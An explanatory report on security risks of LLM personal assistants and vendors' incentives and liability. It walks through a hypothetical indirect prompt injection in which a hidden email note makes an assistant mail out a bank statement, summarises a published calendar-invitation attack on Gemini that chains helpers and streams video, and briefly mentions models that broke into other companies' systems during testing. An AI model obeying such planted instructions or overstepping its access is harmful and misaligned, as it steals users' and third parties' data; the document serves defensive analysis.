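# Security risks of LLM personal assistants and the responsibility of their vendors

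## What these assistants do, how they are attacked, and what is in dispute

A personal assistant is software, built on a large language model (LLM), that reads a person's private data and acts through their apps and accounts. An LLM is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can only produce text on its own, so a company turns it into an assistant by adding software that fetches the user's mail, files and web pages and carries out the commands the model writes, such as sending a message or paying a bill. Most assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations. The company that offers the assistant is its vendor, and the link that gives the assistant access to an outside app or account, such as a mailbox or a calendar, is a connector.

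By the end of 2026 most of the large AI companies had an LLM personal assistant. Meta's Muse, which came out in September, can open a browser, fill out forms, send email and buy things. It asks the user before it sends or buys, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people downloaded its app in little over a month, by a Sensor Tower estimate in Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. OpenAI announced its "dots" on September 29. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that they connect to over 4,000 apps. By December OpenAI was offering them to Plus subscribers worldwide, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude Duet is still a preview with a waiting list in the United States. It connects to more than 6,000 apps and can check a user's mail and calendar every few hours,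 according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and Shivam's *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* notes that it keeps running when the user's device is off. Instinct, a start-up, has an assistant that takes instructions by text message. Apple rebuilt Siri in June, but the new version does much less on its own than the others.

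### Why a piece of text can take control

An LLM receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched email as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Developers can label the parts, and they train models to ignore commands in fetched material. But the labels are tokens too, and the training only makes a model more likely to ignore such commands, which is weaker protection than a rule enforced by the surrounding software. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

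Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, compared this to an old weakness of the telephone network in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security. In the 1960s, callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, which stopped particular tricks but left the underlying weakness in place. The problem ended only when AT&T redesigned its switches and moved the control signals to a separate channel. Nobody knows how to do the same for an LLM, partly because mixing data and instructions is useful. For example, an assistant that reads "the meeting has moved to three o'clock" in a colleague's email should act on it.

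Prompt injection is similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the values separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a fix, because a model only predicts the next token (quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*).

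Willison coined the term "prompt injection", and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) described the form of it that threatens personal assistants. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the person typing was the attacker. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the victim's assistant will later read, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker might put them on a web page and wait for a search to bring it up, email them to the victim, or persuade the victim to copy and paste them. The instructions can sit in an image or in text that a human reader cannot see, and a short first instruction can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

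Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. They list possible harms including stolen data, fraud, false summaries and a service that stops working. Two others on the list matter especially for assistants. If the model copies the injected text into its memory, the attack survives into later sessions. An assistant that both reads and sends mail can also pass the text to the user's contacts, whose assistants may do the same. This makes the text a worm, a program that spreads itself from one victim to the next.

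Computer security has long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", meaning a program that holds authority on someone's behalf and that an outsider without that authority tricks into using it. The NCSC calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies. Its paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools the model can use.

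### One attack from start to finish

Suppose Maria, who owns a small shop, has linked her assistant to her mailbox. A stranger sends her a message that looks like a dull note from a supplier. Near the bottom, in pale type, the stranger tells any software handling the mailbox that the supplier needs her latest bank statement for a credit check, and gives an address to send it to. Maria never opens the message. The next morning she asks the assistant to go through her unread mail and deal with anything routine.

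The vendor's software fetches the unread messages through the mail connector and places them after Maria's request in the model's input. Her request covers tasks like answering a supplier, so the model writes a command to search the mailbox for a bank statement. The software runs the search, which Maria's account is allowed to do, and adds the statement to the input. The model then writes a second command, to send the statement to the address in the note. The mail service delivers the message because the login is valid and comes from an app that Maria has approved. Finally, the model writes her a summary that lists four newsletters, an invoice due on Friday, and one supplier request that has been dealt with.

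Nobody stole a password, and the mail service worked as designed. OpenAI describes a very similar hypothetical case, with tax documents instead of the bank statement, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Several things could have stopped the theft. A filter (a classifier or rule that tries to recognise malicious text) might have caught the note before the model acted on it. The model's training might have led it to ignore the sentence. The software might have asked Maria before sending anything, as Muse does, though the outcome would then have depended on how closely she read a question about a supplier on a busy morning.

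The attack was possible because the assistant met Willison's three conditions for data theft: it had access to private data, it read untrusted content, and it could send data out. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. Access to a mailbox nearly meets all three, because a mailbox holds private documents, accepts mail from strangers, and sends mail. Data can also leave by other routes. Loading an image from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, can send stolen text to whoever runs the server at that address.

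The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants the assistant to delete Maria's files or order goods on her card does not need to get data out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a broader test, in which the attacker needs a way to influence the system and the system needs a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

### What the attack is not

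In a jailbreak, the user tries to defeat the model's rules, for example to get a recipe for a weapon, whereas in prompt injection the user is the victim. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore prompt injection, because they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its vendor.

A break-in at the vendor's servers is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker steals stored data or credentials by conventional means. Conventional precautions help against it. Meta, for instance, keeps passwords in secure storage so that Muse can use them without reading them. This protects the passwords, but it would not have helped Maria, because her attacker could use an assistant that was already logged in and didn't need her password.

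An assistant can also send a bank statement to the wrong person without being attacked, because it mixed up two suppliers with similar names. Meta has admitted that Muse will make mistakes. The user's loss may be the same as in an attack, but there is no attacker to share the blame, and better defences against malicious text would not prevent the mistake.

Privacy harms can also occur without an attacker. They come from collecting, using or disclosing information about a person, and the vendor itself can cause them, for example by training a model on conversations that a user thought were private. Meta lets people opt out of such training and says that Muse does not share conversations with Meta's advertising systems. The vendor's role matters for any argument that vendors will protect users out of self-interest, because a vendor that loses money when thieves steal data may well make money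 by using the same data itself.

### Who is involved, and three meanings of "responsible"

Besides the attacker, five parties were involved in what happened to Maria's statement. The model developer trained the LLM. The vendor built the assistant around it and offered it to her. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each do both, but a vendor can also build on another company's model. The connector owner runs the link to the outside service, and may be the mail provider or an independent programmer. Maria, the user, decided what to link. The third parties are the customers and staff whom the statement may name, and who never agreed to any of this.

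Dangerous combinations of tools are now harder to attribute to a hobbyist's choice. In June 2025 Willison wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft flaws that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave, but that they could not protect people who combined tools from different sources themselves. He was referring to the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that lets anyone write a connector. A year and a half later, vendors advertise the ability to combine tools, with thousands of connectors, as the main attraction. Outside services can also choose to refuse access to assistants. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop, citing privacy and security risks, though it also earns a good part of its profit from showing advertisements to human shoppers.

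People who ask whether a vendor is "responsible" for a loss like Maria's may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the vendor caused the loss, meaning that it would not have happened without the vendor's design. The vendor did cause Maria's loss in this sense, but so did the attacker and Maria herself. The second is whether the vendor is to blame, which depends on what it knew, what it could have done at reasonable cost, and what it told her. The third is whether the law requires the vendor to pay. The answers often differ. For example, a bank may have to refund a fraudulent card payment even if it did nothing wrong, and a careless company may owe nothing because its contract excludes the claim.

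### The dispute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, objected that the letter drew attention away from more immediate harms, including security risks. They warned that attackers could hack LLM-based personal assistants to make them reveal people's data or take harmful actions, and could set off worms that spread through LLMs. These attacks did not require better models than those already on sale. Kapoor and Narayanan thought a pause was the wrong tool because LLMs were cheap to build and the knowledge of how to do so was widespread. They wanted applications regulated through product safety and consumer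 protection, with different measures for a search engine, a personal assistant and a medical tool.

Their post leaves open whether vendors would fix the problem without being made to. An obvious reply is that they would, because a vendor whose assistants rob their own users will soon have no users. This self-interest argument has four premises:

1. Mass hacks are possible, meaning that one attack method could compromise many users' assistants within a short time.
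2. A mass hack would cost the vendor dearly.
3. That cost is enough to make the vendor invest in prevention.
4. The investment works.

The warning and the reply both rely on premise 1, which is plausible. Many users rely on the same model, so wording that deceives one person's assistant has a fair chance of deceiving another's, and sending a million emails is cheap. Models do not respond the same way every time, but a mass mailing can succeed without that. OpenAI reports that one malicious email from 2025 worked in half of its tests when the user made a particular request, which would be plenty for a mass mailing. A bigger problem for the self-interest argument is that it covers only mass hacks. A thief who quietly robs a few hundred shopkeepers like Maria over a year may never give the vendor a reason to worry.

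Premise 2 also has some support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to make money from subscriptions and a share of the purchases it handles, and frightened customers would neither subscribe nor buy through it. But victims first have to notice the loss and trace it to the assistant, and Maria has only a summary that mentions a supplier.

With premise 3, the question becomes how large the amounts are and whose losses the vendor counts. The vendor's accounts do not include the harm to Maria's customers. Security also makes the assistant less convenient, since every request for approval adds back some of the work it was supposed to save, and vendors are competing for users in a crowded market.

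The vendors' own statements bear most directly on premise 4. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected steady work to reduce the risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Muse Spark, from the model line behind Muse, is susceptible to such attacks when it acts as an agent, as are many of its rivals. Large vendors can watch all their users at once and shut down a new attack soon after it appears, an advantage Willison grants to OpenAI. That would shorten a mass hack, but the first people it reached would still be robbed.

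Relying on self-interest alone requires all four premises to hold. But a failure of premise 4 would be a problem for both sides, because a law cannot make a vendor install a defence that nobody has invented. A law could still decide who pays when the defences fail and give vendors a reason to sell assistants that can do less.

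## What economic theory predicts about vendors' incentives

Economic theory is mainly relevant to premises 2 and 3 of the self-interest argument, which concern how much a mass hack would cost the vendor and whether that cost is enough to make the vendor pay for prevention. Theory can show which losses a profit-seeking vendor has reason to count, but not how large they would be.

### The self-interest argument at full strength

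The argument is most persuasive for a large and sudden attack. Suppose someone finds wording that makes a popular assistant forward its user's bank statements, emails it to ten million people and has a hundred thousand statements a day later. The victims all use the same product, so journalists can name it, and users can quickly unlink their mailboxes. People put up with a word processor that crashes, but few would keep an assistant that sends their bank statements to strangers, and many of those who leave will have lost nothing themselves. The vendor knows all this beforehand and has the engineers, logs and money to do something about it. Self-interest is enough to make it act, so a law requiring it to be careful would add little besides paperwork.

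Narayanan and Kapoor, who had warned about hacked assistants two years earlier, make a similar argument about AI accidents in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think market forces will often give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes.

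Cruise's case is decent evidence that carelessness can ruin a company. It is weaker evidence that the market alone would punish carelessness, because Cruise fell behind partly when regulators took away its licence.

### What a safeguard is worth, and to whom

An example with invented figures shows where the argument can go wrong even if every hack is visible. An assistant has 100 million users. A mass hack would cost each user $50 on average in stolen money and lost time, and would cost third parties, such as people named in stolen documents, another $20 per user. The vendor would lose $10 of business per user. The chance of such a hack is 2% a year, and a safeguard would cut it to 1%.

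One mass hack would therefore cost users $5 billion, third parties $2 billion and the vendor $1 billion. The safeguard lowers the annual probability of such a hack by one percentage point, so it is worth $50 million a year to users and $20 million to third parties, but only $10 million to the vendor. If it costs $30 million a year, users and third parties together gain $70 million, more than twice its price, but the vendor loses $20 million a year by installing it. A vendor that looks only at profit will leave it out, even though it wants no hack to happen.

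Economists call the missing $70 million an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision caused it. Pollution is the standard example. *Information Security Economics* recounts that Camp and Wolfram applied the idea to computers in 2000, because someone who connects an insecure PC to the internet, like someone who burns coal, does not bear the full cost. They proposed a trade in vulnerability credits, modelled on carbon credits.

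A more familiar remedy is liability, which makes the vendor compensate people for their losses. A vendor that must compensate its users in full has $50 per user at stake. Compensated users may well stay. If they do, the vendor no longer loses the $10 of business, and the safeguard is worth $50 million a year to it. If the vendor must compensate third parties too, the safeguard is worth $70 million a year.

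| Whom the vendor must compensate | Yearly value of the safeguard to the vendor if compensated users stay | The same if users leave anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10 million | $10 million |
| Users only | $50 million | $60 million |
| Users and third parties | $70 million | $80 million |

If the safeguard costs $30 million, liability to users is enough by itself to make the vendor install it. If it costs $60 million, liability is enough only if users would leave despite the compensation. The $80 million in the last cell is slightly too high, because some of the vendor's lost business goes to its rivals, and what they gain is not a loss to society as a whole.

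The argument that self-interest will lead vendors to invest enough in security depends heavily on how much they would lose if users left after a mass hack. Suppose each user is worth $100 in future profit. If one in ten would leave, the vendor loses an average of $10 per user. If seven in ten would leave, it loses $70 per user and will buy every safeguard worth having, even without a law. A defender of the argument therefore has to show either that a very large share of users would leave or that the harm to everyone else would be small. Finding out how much vendors actually lose requires evidence from past hacks.

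The safeguard in the example is all or nothing, whereas a real vendor can buy a little more security or a little less. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, treats it that way. Let P(x) be the probability that a system holds up when a company puts in effort x, let c be the cost of one unit of effort, and let v be what the company itself gains if the system holds. The company adds effort until

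v × P′(x) = c

where P′(x) is the extra safety that the last unit bought. If other people have a further stake h in the same system, the effort should continue until

(v + h) × P′(x) = c

Each unit of effort reduces the risk less than the one before, so a vendor that considers only its own loss, v, stops too early. A fine equal to h, the losses of users and third parties, corrects this if the vendor must pay it whenever the system fails, because the vendor then has v + h to lose. With the invented figures, a vendor that faces no fine stops when the next dollar would lower the yearly risk by less than one in a billion. Counting the losses of users and third parties would justify spending until the next dollar would lower it by less than one in seven billion.

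### Privacy, where the vendor may profit from the harm

Suppose the same vendor considers using its customers' mail to choose which advertisements to show them. It would gain $5 per user, again an invented figure, and lose $1 per user because some would leave. Users who thought their mail was private would lose $8 each. The vendor would gain a net $4 per user, or $400 million in all, and its users would be $800 million worse off.

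The vendor in the hacking example would have accepted a free safeguard, but here it would refuse one because giving up the practice would cost it $400 million. A vendor has some incentive to improve security, though too little, but it can have an incentive to reduce privacy. In theory, liability would work here too. If the vendor had to compensate each user for their $8 loss, it would lose $4 per user instead of gaining $4, and would give up the practice.

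The $8 figure is the least reliable of these numbers. Narayanan told Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype* (2024), that privacy has less to do with the monetary value of data than with social norms and how people want to relate to one another. A court or regulator would have trouble calculating a fine from those norms and preferences.

Vendors have a real incentive to use their users' data. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* points out that Google and Meta earn their money from advertising and Amazon from placing products in its marketplace, and the organisation expects advertising to be central to assistants as well. In August 2024, Anthropic did not train its models on users' data without their permission. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*,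 called this admirable but predicted that it would put the company at a disadvantage once it built more products, because an assistant that writes email improves by training on email.

Customers sometimes force a vendor to back down. Microsoft announced a feature that would take a screenshot of a user's PC every few seconds, to give its AI a memory of what the person had been doing, and retreated after a public outcry. In the terms of the example, the outcry raised the $1 above $5. The public could object because Microsoft had announced the feature, but a change in how a vendor uses stored mail is much harder to notice.

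The contrast between security and privacy is also weaker than it looks from the two sets of figures, because vendors make money from the conditions that lead to hacks. According to Privacy International, developers want an assistant to have access to as many apps, sensors and accounts as possible, with as little friction as possible. Every connection makes the assistant more useful, but also more valuable to a thief. In the first example, raising the risk from 1% to 2% costs the vendor 10 cents per user a year and everyone else 70 cents. If broader access or an earlier launch brings in more than 10 cents per user, the vendor will choose the higher risk. Security still differs from privacy only in that the vendor earns nothing from the theft itself.

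Data theft is also both a security failure and a loss of privacy. Maria suffered both when the stranger received her statement, and so did any customer whose name was on it. The two problems make each other worse, since a thief can steal whatever data a vendor keeps for training or advertising. But solving one does not solve the other, and a vendor that does not misuse data may still be easy to attack. When Lambert asked Narayanan about secure processing like Apple's, in which the company running the model cannot see the data, Narayanan replied that this protects only the data going into the model. An assistant still has to work across apps that phones and computers normally keep apart so that a break-in to one does not open the others, and he did not know what to do about that. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) likewise treats the model provider's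 possible misuse of data separately from attacks by outsiders.

### What buyers and victims cannot see

Customers can only punish a vendor for what they can see, and security is hard to see before buying. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) explains this with economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. The market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000, and the good cars stay off the market even though people were willing to pay what they were worth.

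Assistants fit the used-car model quite well. Two of them may summarise the same mailbox equally well, even if one vendor has spent $30 million more on security. The better-protected one may well seem worse in daily use, because it refuses and interrupts more often. Since buyers cannot check the extra protection, the careful vendor has trouble charging more for it. The comparison isn't perfect, because a vendor that has already built its defences cannot walk away from a low price as the owner of a good car can, but the next vendor can decide not to build them.

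Anderson's account suggests that independent testing, the usual answer, works poorly when the vendor pays for it. Under the older American scheme, the Orange Book, the government tested products that it meant to use itself. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and so has a reason to look for the least demanding one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the Common Criteria and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, but vendors of assistants would have the same incentive if they paid for their own certification.

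People can also have trouble seeing where a theft came from. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts transport with social media on this point. A crash is fairly easy to blame on a faulty vehicle, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still argue about which harms come from social media feeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces have arguably failed there. Thefts through an assistant could resemble either case. A mass hack that empties accounts overnight resembles a crash. But if a thief takes a few documents a week and uses them months later to impersonate their owners, the victims may blame their bank, an old password or nobody at all. If such thefts added up to the same $7 billion over ten years, the vendor might lose almost nothing.

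Liability does not solve this problem, because a person who cannot trace a loss to the assistant cannot claim compensation for it. The vendor holds most of the logs that would show whether the assistant caused the loss, but it has little reason to search them carefully if it has no duty to do so and would have to pay compensation if it found evidence.

Even users who find out may stay. Anderson cites a result from the economics of networks that the value of a company's customer base equals the total cost of switching for all its customers. A new user loses nothing by leaving an assistant, but someone with two years of memories in it and forty linked accounts would lose weeks of work, and will put up with a lot to avoid that. The $10 depends on the risk that users will leave, and that risk falls as the assistant becomes more useful.

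### Who does the work when many could

The developer of the model, the owners of the connectors, the mail provider and the user can also help prevent a hack, although the discussion so far has treated the vendor as the only party that could. Each of them would rather that somebody else did it. Economists call this problem free riding, and Varian's model is about it.

He uses a city wall to describe three cases. In the first, safety depends on the total effort of all the builders. In the second, it depends on the lowest point of the wall, and so on the builder who makes the least effort. In the third, there are several walls, and safety depends only on the highest one.

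When security depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar of effort does all the work. Too little work gets done overall, and the wrong party may be doing it, because the one with the most at stake can't always do it most cheaply. For instance, a bank that refunds fraud victims might spend heavily on spotting odd payments when the vendor could have stopped the stolen instruction at lower cost.

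If one party acts first and the others can see what it did, total effort in the economic model is the same or lower than if all acted at once, because the first party may be able to do little and leave the rest to the others. Assistants are built in sequence: a developer releases a model, a vendor builds a product on it, and connector owners attach their services. A developer that releases a model with modest resistance to hidden instructions can expect vendors to add filters. A company that is both developer and vendor, such as Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, has no separate vendor to leave the filters to, which is a point in favour of the self-interest argument.

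The weakest-link case fits connectors better. If an attacker can get in through any one of several thousand connectors, the security of the whole system depends on the connector owner who cares least about security or finds it most expensive. In Varian's model, if participants' costs differ, such systems become less reliable as they add participants, because a larger group is likely to include a weaker one. The vendor can avoid this by choosing whose connectors to admit, but a wide choice of connectors is part of what it sells.

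Anderson repeats Varian's example of carelessness that does not harm the careless party. In 2000, attackers took over thousands of private computers and used them to flood large websites with traffic. A person might pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect himself, but would hardly pay $1 to stop his machine from being used against Amazon. A worm that spreads from one assistant to another would create the same problem, because the user who lets it through may lose nothing.

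### Races and small makers

Vendors can lose ground to competitors through delay or carelessness, but delay usually hurts them sooner. Anderson explained why software companies ship first and repair later, an attitude he summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". When a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, and users find it hard to switch, the first company to become large may keep the market for years, so it is rational to ship an insecure version early. Such a company also has to attract outside programmers, whose add-ons make the product worth having, and strict security makes their work harder. In Anderson's example, Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with enough privilege to bypass them. Vendors who advertise thousands of connectors for their assistants are under similar pressure.

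The history of other industries supports the general point. *AI as Normal Technology* lists races to cut safety among American steamboat operators, mines, meatpackers, garment factories and early aviation companies. In each case, companies could push the cost of poor safety on to others, and customers or workers had trouble judging how safe they were. Narayanan and Kapoor say the race stops once regulation makes companies bear that cost. A rule that applies to every vendor also prevents rivals from undercutting a careful one by skipping the safeguard.

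The evidence about AI companies comes from informed observers, not from company accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in August 2024 that hacking seemed to be the kind of risk companies gave the least attention. They had seen no worm attacks outside demonstrations, and could not tell whether this was because few people used assistants yet or because the vendors' clumsy defences were good enough. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way, and he worried that people might not take the danger seriously until somebody did. The magazine added that the industry was releasing powerful tools with his three dangerous conditions built in. If he was right, vendors were responding to the losses they had seen rather than the losses they should have expected, and such a vendor would buy the safeguard in the example only after the first mass hack.

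In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) was writing about a different danger, AI models that had broken into other companies' systems during development and testing, but the same companies' incentives are involved. He thought it very likely that OpenAI was working hard to understand what had happened, and noted that it had delayed its latest models, but he still expected the pressure to grow revenue to outweigh such caution in the end.

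Self-interest and liability are weaker incentives for small makers, which have less to lose. A start-up with $20 million can lose no more than that, whether its customers leave or a court orders it to pay. If a hack of its assistant would do $200 million of damage, the other $180 million plays no part in its decisions. A programmer who publishes a free connector as a hobby has even less to lose, since there are no sales to protect. The largest vendors could also cause more damage than they can pay for. *AI as Normal Technology* raises the case of an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, where a failure could destroy so much data that the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the underlying problem would be that one company had become so big.

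### What works in the vendors' favour

However, size also strengthens a vendor's incentive to provide safeguards. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year works out to 30 cents per user for a vendor with 100 million users, but $30 per user for a vendor with one million. Externalities also shrink when one vendor serves most of the people involved, because many of the third parties are then its own customers. If half of Maria's customers use the same assistant as she does, the vendor has a business reason to care about half the people named on her statement.

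Repeat business has a similar effect. A vendor that charges by the month, or takes a share of each purchase, has to keep the customer's confidence, whereas a company that sells a gadget once has the money before the customer discovers the flaw. The most profitable uses of an assistant, such as shopping and banking, also require the most confidence. This increases the $10 by an amount that depends on how many victims find out and how hard it is for them to leave.

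Insurers could help as well. An insurer that pays for hacks has a reason to inspect the product honestly, unlike a laboratory that depends on the vendor for its fees. Anderson mentions laboratories where the insurance industry tests equipment for its member companies. An insurer could require a safeguard before selling a policy, or charge less once the vendor had installed one. But a vendor that owes its users nothing has only its own lost business to insure, so insurers would mostly help once vendors have some liability. Mass hacks are also harder to insure than house fires, which mostly happen one at a time, so that everyone else's premiums can cover each one. One successful attack wording could produce claims in the same week from every user of an assistant, and from users of other assistants built on the same model.

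### Making the cheapest avoider pay

If self-interest is too weak, the question is whose incentive the law should strengthen. A common answer in the economics of accident law is the cheapest-avoider (or least-cost-avoider) principle, which says that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party will then weigh the cost of prevention against the whole harm and take the precautions that are worth their cost.

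Anderson gives the example of cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but the difference in fraud fits the theory, and the American banks' lower spending suggests that liability need not ruin the company that bears it.

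For hacked assistants, the vendor seems the natural party to bear the losses. In the first example, halving the risk is worth 50 cents a year to each user. Users won't spend an evening checking connectors for that amount, and it is doubtful how well they could do it. The vendor can halve the risk for everybody at 30 cents per user, and it can put pressure on parties that a victim could never reach. If it had to pay for losses caused by bad connectors, it would soon start inspecting them. Varian similarly suggested that the cost of the flooding attacks of 2000 should fall on the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, who could then push their subscribers to install protection or supply it as part of the service.

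Varian, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, warns that the principle is correct only in rather special circumstances. It holds in the total-effort case, where one party ought to do all the work. A user who knows that the vendor will refund everything has no reason to take care, but in that case her care isn't needed. If safety depends on the weakest link, her carelessness matters a lot. For example, full compensation removes Maria's reason to read the vendor's approval screen, and if she approves everything without reading it, the vendor's work on building a good screen is wasted.

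Varian recommends a negligence rule for such cases. A court decides how much care each party owes, and a party pays only if it did less. In his model, this gives each party reason to take the right amount of care, provided the others do, and this holds in the total-effort case too. But the court has to know what the right amount is. Courts can draw on a century of experience with brakes, whereas the recommended defences for assistants can change within months, and a vendor that has met last year's standard has no legal reason to look for something better. Paying victims regardless of fault avoids that problem, but Varian notes that if payments are generous, every failure will attract many claimants, each asking for as much as possible.

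In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, August and Tunca (2011) compared policies for ordinary software, including making the vendor pay for losses, making it pay part of the cost of updating, and setting a government security standard. In their model, a user who does not install an update also endangers other users. The best policy depends on how expensive updates are for users and how likely attackers are to strike before an update exists. The vendor of an assistant, by contrast, can usually change the model and its filters on its own servers, so fewer users run an old version. Attacks that arrive before anyone has a fix are the larger worry, and only the vendor can prepare for them.

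Liability might also change what attackers do. Varian adds to his model an attacker who, like the defender, compares the cost of his effort with what he stands to gain. If the defender has the better ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs to do only enough to deter him. If the attacker has the better ratio, he keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. The vendor's benefit from defending depends on its own stake, so a law that raises that stake from $1 billion to $7 billion could in principle give the vendor the better ratio without any new technology. This would be hard to achieve for prompt injection, because sending an email costs an attacker almost nothing.

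The usual objection to liability is that it slows useful products. Lambert similarly told Narayanan that Apple's locked-down apps are good for users but seem to stifle innovation, and Narayanan agreed that there is a trade-off. The invented figures illustrate its size. If a $7 billion hack has a 1% chance of happening each year, a vendor that must compensate everyone harmed expects to pay $70 million a year. The safeguard costs another $30 million, which brings the total to a dollar per user per year. If an assistant cannot earn an extra dollar per user each year, it is probably not worth the danger it creates, and the law would do no harm by keeping it off the market.

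The objection is stronger for small companies and in cases where courts get the amounts wrong. A dollar a year is an average, and a vendor would actually owe nothing in most years and $7 billion in a bad one. Alphabet could survive that, but a start-up with the same product and a tenth of the users could not pay $700 million. Investors who understood this might not fund the start-up, even if its assistant were safer. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost over the years, if insurers would agree to sell it. A cap on damages would also keep the start-up in business, but any harm above the cap would again be an externality.

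## Attacks shown on deployed assistants and attacks seen in use

The economic example assumed a 2% chance of a mass hack each year. Replacing that guess with a real figure would require records of how often attackers try to take over assistants and how often they succeed. Most of the evidence instead comes from security researchers who attack an assistant, usually with one of their own accounts as the victim, and report what they made it do. Such demonstrations can support premise 1 of the self-interest argument, that mass hacks are possible, but they cannot show how often criminals carry out these attacks.

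### An invitation sent to Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the Gemini website, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or a shared document, and sent these to their own account. A real attacker would need only the victim's email address. Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini an everyday question, such as what was in the calendar that week. To answer, Gemini read the event titles, which brought the hidden instructions into the conversation.

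Google had designed Gemini to contain such attacks. A main model plans the work and gives tasks to helper programs, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. Only the main model may start a helper, and each helper does not share its working material. But the main model has to see what the calendar helper found, which included the attacker's event title. The hidden instructions told the main model to wait until the user next wrote something like "thanks" and then start a different helper. This got around the rule against one helper starting another, because the command came from the main model.

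Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 attacks on assistants into five classes and rated the risk of each. In one demonstration, after the user asked the assistant about upcoming meetings and thanked it, the phone opened Zoom and streamed video of the user to the attacker.

| Class | What the attacker achieves | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the current conversation | Abusive speech | High |
| | Unwanted investment tips | Medium |
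| | A link to a fake login page | Very high |
| Poisoning long-term memory | False information in later sessions | Low |
| Misusing the same helper | Deleted or added calendar events | Medium |
| Starting another helper | Opened windows in the user's home | Critical |
| | Boiler switched on | High |
| | Lights switched on or off | High |
| Starting another app | Video of the user | Critical |
| | Stolen email | Critical |
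| | A worm | Critical |
| | Stolen meeting details | Very high |
| | The user's location | High |
| | A file downloaded to the phone | Medium |

The researchers newly demonstrated eleven of these attacks. They inferred the fake login page and the worm from attacks that had worked, and took the memory attack from an earlier blog post. The attacks that started another app worked only on Android. The data stolen in the demonstrations was limited to the titles of six meetings and the subject line of an email.

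The ratings combine the harm an attack would do with its likelihood, following a method from the car industry. Likelihood here is the average of six scores between 0 and 3. For almost all the attacks it was

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

The scores stand for ordinary equipment, the skills of a computer science graduate, an opportunity at any time, knowledge of the victim's email address, less than a day's preparation, and a routine action by the user. Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The term is misleading because the scores measure how easy an attack is, and an easy attack may still be rare if few people want to carry it out. The paper rates 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, but its list shows ten out of 14, or 71%.

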